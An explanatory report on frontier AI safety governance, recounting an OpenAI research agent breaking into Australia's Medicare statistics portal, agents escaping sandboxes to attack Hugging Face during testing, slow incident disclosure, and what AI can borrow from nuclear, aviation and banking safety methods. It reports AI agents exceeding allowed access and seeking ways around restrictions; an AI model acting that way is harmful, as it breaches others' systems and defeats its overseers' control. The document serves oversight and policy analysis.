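The Australian committee had a local reason to be interested. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, show how slowly the news travelled:

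| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

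OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days, and found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then failed to give notice for another 29 days, although its security team already knew. A 72-hour notification limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit on 27 August.

OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

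A developer can avoid part of this delay by deciding, before it gives an agent internet access, who will notify the owner of an affected system, how soon, and how to reach a person instead of an inbox. The owner needs this notice even if the developer also reports to a regulator, because only the owner can fix the vulnerability.

### What the incidents reveal about company frameworks

Both incidents involved internal models running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing and reducing severe risks to models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. That exception might apply to the agents that escaped their sandboxes, but it seems less likely to apply to an agent that went too far while looking up health statistics. A framework designed mainly around release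 can miss harm during development.

The Hugging Face incident also showed that testing a model with its safeguards switched off creates some of the danger that capability thresholds are meant to control. The framework should therefore treat testing as hazardous, with its own limits and safeguards.

The incidents fit two of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found across the industry: the lack of a process for finding unfamiliar risks, and uncertainty about who makes the final decision. But they can't show that a company with a higher score would have avoided them, because nobody has compared incident rates across companies. They also can't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a company that never searched would appear to have had fewer incidents. The July attack is also little evidence of how OpenAI's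 public products behave. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its production instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this figure.

### Near misses and incident reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the cloud agent tries to delete a live database and a reviewer refuses permission, the retailer loses nothing, but the firm learns that the agent chose the wrong database.

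Near misses are worth studying because they are much more common than accidents. With the redesign, the firm expects about one deletion every five years but around six attempts a year. If it studied only the deletions, it might wait five years to learn anything. If it also recorded the attempts, it might notice after a year that most began with a wrong label, and correct the labels before anyone lost any orders.

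For this to work, the reviewer has to report the attempt even though it caused no harm. Someone then has to look for its cause, compare it with reports from other customers and pass the lesson on. People and companies won't report much if the report is likely to be used against them, especially when the mistake was their own. OpenAI's warnings in May and June nearly qualified as near misses, and another developer that had heard about them could have checked its own test systems.

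The laws described earlier require reports of certain serious incidents in the EU, California and soon New York. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies in Australia still decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach by one of their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

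On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the Medicare breach. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well the remedies fit the causes. One recommendation is to consider requiring that misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents be reported within set deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself doesn't create a duty or set a start date.

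The government also announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier AI companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator could penalise them if they didn't. The government has not yet defined an incident or said how quickly companies would have to report one.

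The review recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The parliamentary committee's version would stop regulators from using the information in a required report to impose a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. This is a reasonable compromise, because full immunity would let a careless company escape punishment by reporting first, and without any protection its lawyers would have a reason to keep every report as short as possible.

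The definition of an incident will matter as much as the deadline. A company could keep warnings like those of May and June to itself if the definition covers only events that cause damage. If it covers every case of misaligned behaviour, a developer that runs billions of tests could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. A narrower rule would require a report whenever an agent gets outside the environment its developer assigned to it, whether or not it does harm there. Under that rule, the reporting period for the Hugging Face incident would have started in late May.

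## Deciding what to borrow from nuclear power, aviation and other industries

A law requiring AI developers to report near misses would copy a practice from aviation. Many proposals for AI are based on the same reasoning, that developers should adopt a practice because it made an older industry safer. This reasoning works only if AI shares the feature that made the practice succeed there, so evaluating a proposal requires identifying that feature and checking whether AI has it.

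Airlines benefit from sharing near-miss reports because many of them fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault that one crew notices may soon affect another. This overlap is unusually large in AI, where thousands of customers may use the same version of a model. Near-miss reporting should therefore work well for AI too, although a lesson about one version may be out of date within months.

By the same standard, drug trials are less useful to borrow from. Doctors can use a trial to predict a drug's effects because the patients in it have the same illness as the people who will take the drug later. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and some models, unlike drugs, can recognise when they are being tested. Researchers can still run a trial on a narrow question, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but no trial could justify approving a model for every use.

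Kierans and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely to follow older industries. Some people would apply the control structures of safety-critical industries to frontier AI with only minor adjustments. Researchers who tried STPA and FMEA on machine learning found that both revealed hazards, but that developers also had to keep monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues favour matching each legal or regulatory tool to the kind of harm it handles best. This approach is also sensible for safety methods, because an industry can be a good model for some methods but not others.

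### Eight features to check

The table below compares five industries with frontier AI. "Independent failures" means that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and "ease of copying" means how easily whatever does the harm can be copied.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Banking | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each approved condition | Mostly | Depends on the system | No |
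| Understood mechanism | Largely | Largely | Often only in part | In part | Software yes, attackers less so | Poorly |
| Failure records | Few accidents, many records of faulty parts | Long and widely shared | Trials and reports of side effects | Long, but with few great crises | Patchy | Short and patchy |
| Independent failures | Partly, by design | Partly, by design | Mostly, between patients | No, banks can fail together | No, attacks spread | No, many customers share one model |
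| Adversaries | Some | Some | Few | Fraudsters | Yes | Yes, in misuse |
| Ease of copying | Very hard | Hard | Requires manufacturing | Rivals can imitate risky products | Easy | Easy for anyone with the weights |
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Very fast |
| Agreement on the danger | Strong | Strong | Strong | Broad | Broad | Partial, and weakest on loss of control |

Nuclear power, a popular comparison, differs from frontier AI in almost every row. Cybersecurity comes closest, but a developer who copies it is borrowing from an industry that still struggles with the same problems. Touzet and colleagues explain that many organisations don't share data about breaches, that attacks can spread from one system to another, and that attackers adapt so quickly that models built on past data soon become obsolete.

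Good tests can make up for one missing feature, an understanding of how the technology works, but only if they resemble real use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators can approve a drug with a poorly understood mechanism if trials show that it works and is safe enough.

### Proving survival and estimating accidents

Safety engineers have two main ways of analysing a dangerous system. The first, deterministic analysis, starts with a short list of accidents that the system has to survive, which nuclear engineers call design-basis accidents. For a sudden break in a reactor's cooling system, for example, the designer assumes that the break has happened and that the worst single failure of a safety system occurs at the same moment, then shows through physics or tests that the emergency cooling still prevents damage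 to the core. The analysis doesn't consider how likely the break is, and the design either passes or fails.

A probabilistic analysis is meant to cover every credible accident and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. For a reactor, this can mean thousands of accident sequences, which analysts build from event trees and fault trees. They work on three levels: damage to the core, the escape of radioactive material, and the effects on people and the environment outside. As a hypothetical example, if the core were damaged once in 20,000 years and the containment then failed one time in ten, radioactive material would escape once in 200,000 years.

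The deterministic analyst deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, while the probabilistic analyst tries to be realistic. Each method covers a weakness in the other. If a plant can survive a broken pipe, its designer doesn't need to know whether pipes break once a century or once in 10,000 years. But the deterministic method offers no assurance about accidents that aren't on the list, including combinations of small faults that nobody thought worth listing.

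The retailer with the cloud agent could use both. For a deterministic test, the retailer might assume that the agent deletes every live database in one night while the monitor is off, and require the shop to reopen within four hours. Staff could run this test on a copy of the system without knowing how often the agent goes wrong. The software firm's estimate of 0.186 deletions a year shows whether the agent meets the limit and which causes the engineers should fix first.

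Touzet and colleagues compare how five industries combine the two approaches:

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive stated accidents | Analysts estimate thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Companies rate the likelihood and severity of hazards |
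| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a known flaw is | Simulations estimate losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must withstand fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Statistical models estimate the likelihood of losses |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must show that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Analysts estimate risks only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

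The balance between fixed rules and companies' own search for hazards varies for good reasons. Aviation relied mainly on fixed design rules until the late 1990s, when regulators recognised that following them didn't prevent accidents caused by a mixture of procedures, technology and human behaviour. Since 2013 an international standard has required safety management systems, in which companies look for hazards themselves, but the fixed rule about engine failure still applies.

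The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest. It certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence, such as a measurement or a test of materials, and doesn't accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them in the same way. The Navy also keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing separate, so that people can check each one independently.

Value at risk, a common measure of risk in banking, is the loss that a bank won't exceed with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose the software firm has a 1% chance each year of a faulty model version that costs customers $20 million, and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of years, is $4 million, because one in five of those years contains the disaster. Expected shortfall is the better measure for rare and very large losses,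 and an AI developer can use it unchanged.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that every industry they examined combines deterministic and probabilistic elements, and that AI should too. The evidence is weaker for cybersecurity than for the others. A software flaw's severity score doesn't prove that a company would survive an attack, so cybersecurity, the industry most like AI, offers the weakest guarantees.

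### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers took decades to produce useful probabilities, and their first full attempt was nearly a disaster for the method. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, managed without them in the late 1940s. Its advisers relied on distance and proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor:

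distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The 250-megawatt B reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for weapons, needed a radius of 5 miles (0.01 × √250,000). The advisers admitted that the rule reflected their ignorance. When they applied it to all the reactors at Hanford, the circles extended beyond the site's borders, although Hanford was huge and remote.

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. The company tried this but struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics. In 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded.

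Meanwhile, the AEC had a public relations problem. In 1957 it had published a study of the worst accident a civilian reactor could have, with alarming estimates of the damage and no realistic estimate of the probability. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability, because giving one would imply that it could be known. An update in 1965 found even worse consequences, because reactors had become larger. A company hired by the AEC estimated the probability at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognised that the estimates were unrealistic, partly because of uncertainty about common-cause failures, and didn't publish the update.

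Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see it in 1970. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the AEC led a team of more than 50 people for three years. The team used fault trees, which engineers had developed for missiles and aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's role as regulator, published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

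The study examined only two reactors, but its executive summary confidently compared the danger of nuclear power in general with hurricanes and plane crashes. The NRC said in its press release that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics found the comparison inappropriate because the odds of a poker hand can be calculated exactly, while the study's probabilities were very uncertain.

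After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a panel of outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel praised the fault trees and the method as a whole. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. The study team had too little data in many cases and couldn't put numbers on common-cause failures. It had also ignored or evaded some valid criticism of its draft.

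The NRC accepted these findings. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew the commission's endorsement of the executive summary and called the study's estimate of the overall risk unreliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, but could estimate absolute probabilities with it only if they had adequate data and allowed for the uncertainty.

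Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. Pumps failed, then a valve stuck open and let coolant escape while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Designers had worried most about large breaks in the cooling system, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than people had thought.

The accident revived support for the method. Official inquiries called for more use of it, and by 1982 the NRC's new chairman considered it important for licence reviews, reactor design and deciding what to inspect. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule about plants losing all alternating-current power, another danger that the study had identified. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, argues in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology,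 because analysts could concentrate on making reactors safer.

Three Mile Island supported the team's list of dangerous sequences, but one accident can't confirm a probability. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* also remarks that because things turned out well, later histories make the method's success look inevitable. That success wasn't inevitable, and AI developers might not be as lucky with their own methods.

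Like the AEC, AI companies assess the risks of a product they want the public to accept, so they face a similar temptation. They can follow the NRC's 1979 instructions almost word for word by using the estimates to compare safeguards and find weak points, stating the uncertainty, and letting outsiders criticise a draft before anyone announces an overall figure. However, a model has no parts like the pumps and valves whose failure records Rasmussen's team could look for.

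### Why current models can't supply deterministic proof

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI would be so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to give deterministic proof that their systems are safe against them. They conclude that developers can't supply this proof for current models. Nobody can write a complete and stable list of accidents for a system with so many uses and such unpredictable abilities. A clearly defined safety boundary might not hold, because a model may find a way around it. Nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as loss of control, either. They therefore want much more research into provably safe AI systems.

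The conclusion about current models is convincing, but deterministic analysis does not meet the demand for zero in any industry. It shows that a system survives a list of accidents under stated assumptions. Bartel reports that American reactor designers had to plan for a loss of outside power but not for a meteor strike, which they considered possible but not credible. Sometimes the list is wrong. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators at Fukushima, both decided before construction began, made the 2011 accident worse. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident let serious safety problems persist while companies complied with formal procedures.

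Developers can come closer to proof for the ordinary software around a model. If the retailer keeps its live databases in an account for which the agent has no password or other means of access, engineers can check every route into that account without knowing what the agent will try. The guarantee holds only if they have thought of every route. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026 even though the company had tested it.

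When a system does something its designers can't explain, a safe outcome is poor evidence that it will be safe next time. On flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the space shuttle's seals without destroying the shuttle, and managers found this reassuring. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who called the damage a warning "that something is wrong". An AI agent getting onto the internet without permission should also count as a warning, even if it does no harm.

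### What the nuclear analogy can teach

Researchers compare AI with nuclear technology so often that the comparison has its own literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works. She searched academic databases and the web for work in English and followed up references. Each work had to draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or governance and make recommendations about AI. She sorts them into four groups:

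- the early years of a powerful technology, including physicists' attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret
- strategy between rival countries, such as deterrence and arms races
- international institutions and agreements, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)
- domestic safety regulation, including the management of risk, inspections, liability and the investigation of accidents

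Works on domestic regulation mostly draw on nuclear power, while other works mostly draw on weapons and arms control. The difference matters because much of the criticism of nuclear comparisons is about weapons. Hatz reports that critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose. They also say that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and that governments don't agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima. Kierans and colleagues avoid some of these objections by comparing AI only with civilian power stations, although AI still changes faster than power stations and is easier to copy.

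Hatz mainly argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against mistakes, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The IAEA is a good example of how a difference can be instructive. Its inspectors track nuclear material, which is physical and hard to produce. Nobody can track copies of a program in the same way, so some researchers have proposed monitoring the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. This is still only a partial match, because chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium, and once someone releases a trained model's weights, controls on chips can't undo the release.

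Past cases can also show why an attractive plan might fail. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that preserved one country's lead would probably look just as unfair to that country's rivals. Another work describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and concludes that a leading AI developer couldn't count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work.

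Hatz is right that a failed comparison can teach something, but if similarities and differences both count in the analogy's favour, almost nothing could count against it. A difference can give a regulator reason to abandon a method without providing any evidence for a replacement. The review also can't show that nuclear history is more informative than other comparisons, because it includes only works that use the nuclear analogy. Hatz acknowledges related limits, including that nobody can rerun history with a different policy.

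### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety isn't a property of a model, defend a rival comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a tool they can control rather than as something like a separate species. They don't mean that its effects will be small.

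No single agency approves electricity for all its uses. Electricians follow wiring rules, appliance makers follow product standards, and medical equipment has its own rules. If AI were regulated the same way, a medical regulator would oversee a system that reads X-rays and a banking regulator would oversee one that approves loans. This approach suits the hospital with its chatbot very well, because the people who understand the setting know the most about the danger.

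In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. For catastrophic risks, he and Kapoor recommend resilience, or making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures to prevent a superintelligent AI from escaping control would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its real harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

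The July attack on Hugging Face gives their policy some support, because defences at the target worked sooner than controls at the source. Those defences would also have helped against a human attacker.

The same incident weakens the comparison with electricity. The agents did the damage during a test, before there was any product for a medical or banking regulator to oversee. Electricity also lacks several features that made the attack possible. The agents looked for ways around their restrictions, which an electric current can't do. Agents are also much harder to predict than circuits, and an AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file.

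Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal group can use a new model without institutional approval. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for different reasons. People can therefore agree on stronger defences even if they disagree about what kind of technology AI is.

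Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the 2025 AI Action Plan, takes a position between the two. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues against a licensing agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that such an agency would concentrate a great deal of power and attract political pressure from the industry and its opponents.

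Writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ball thinks the government's hands-off approach that suited computers and the internet is unlikely to work for AI, which "really is different". He would require transparency about the most serious risks, fund specialised government testing, and create a network of private organisations to check developers' claims about their safeguards.

His objection about scope is strong against a licence that covers everything a model might do, but weaker against one limited to a few severe dangers, such as the cyberattacks and biological weapons on his own list. A nuclear regulator doesn't have to judge every use of the electricity a plant produces. The worry about concentrated power applies even to a narrow licence. Private verifiers have a weakness too, because a company that chooses and pays its own inspector may choose a lenient one.

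### Which methods transfer

The test gives different answers for different methods:

| Method and home industry | What makes it work there | Result for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and near misses (aviation) | Many users share the same equipment | Transfers as it is |
| Burden of proof on the developer (nuclear power, aviation) | The developer has the most information | Transfers as it is |
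| Separating designers from checkers (submarines) | People judge their own work too kindly | Transfers as it is |
| Stress tests and expected shortfall (banking) | They concentrate on rare, very large losses | Transfer as they are |
| Probabilistic analysis (nuclear power) | Known parts with records of failure | Needs change: use it mainly for comparisons |
| Randomised trials (medicines) | A fixed use and similar users | Need change: one narrow question at a time |
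| Licences (nuclear power, medicines) | A defined product or activity | Need change: limit them to a few severe risks |
| Control of materials (nuclear power) | Scarce materials that inspectors can detect | Needs change: chips are only a partial substitute |
| Repairs after release (cybersecurity) | The maker can send a repair to its users | Need change: they work for hosted models only |
| Deterministic proof (nuclear power, submarines) | An understood mechanism | Fails for the model, can work for software around it |
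| Tracing software to its requirements (aviation) | People wrote each part for a reason | Fails for the model, can work for software around it |
| A failure limit per hour of use (aviation) | An hour of flight is a meaningful unit | Fails without a defined use |

The methods that transfer unchanged mostly concern people and organisations. Engineers who check their own work have the same bias whether they built a submarine or a chatbot. Placing the burden of proof on the developer also concerns people, because it determines who has to persuade whom. Wasil and colleagues note that regulators may demand evidence of safety even for infant cribs. But a regulator who adopts this rule has to specify how much evidence is enough. No developer could provide deterministic proof that a frontier model is safe, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should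 make that decision openly.

Other methods need adapting, mainly because general-purpose AI has no fixed use and changes quickly. A probabilistic analysis of a reactor can stay useful for years if the plant changes little. For a model, analysts have to repeat the analysis with every important new version, so a small set of well-chosen scenarios is more practical than thousands. Campos and colleagues suggest doing most of this work before the final training run. Analysts can build the scenarios, set the limits and plan the safeguards in advance, so that once the model exists, they mainly have to measure its abilities and look for new risks.

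It is harder to decide what to borrow for repairs. A developer that hosts its model can replace it for everyone at once, faster than any aircraft maker could repair a fleet, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't recall them.

Aviation's software rules don't work for an AI model because its behavior comes from training rather than from code that people wrote. The DO-178C standard requires companies to document software and keep it traceable throughout its life, so that an auditor can follow each requirement through to the finished program. Training produces billions of numbers, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "never delete a live database". A company can still meet such a standard for the permission system around the model, because people wrote that system line by line. A customer who hears that an AI product meets aviation standards should ask whether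 the claim covers the model or only the software around it.
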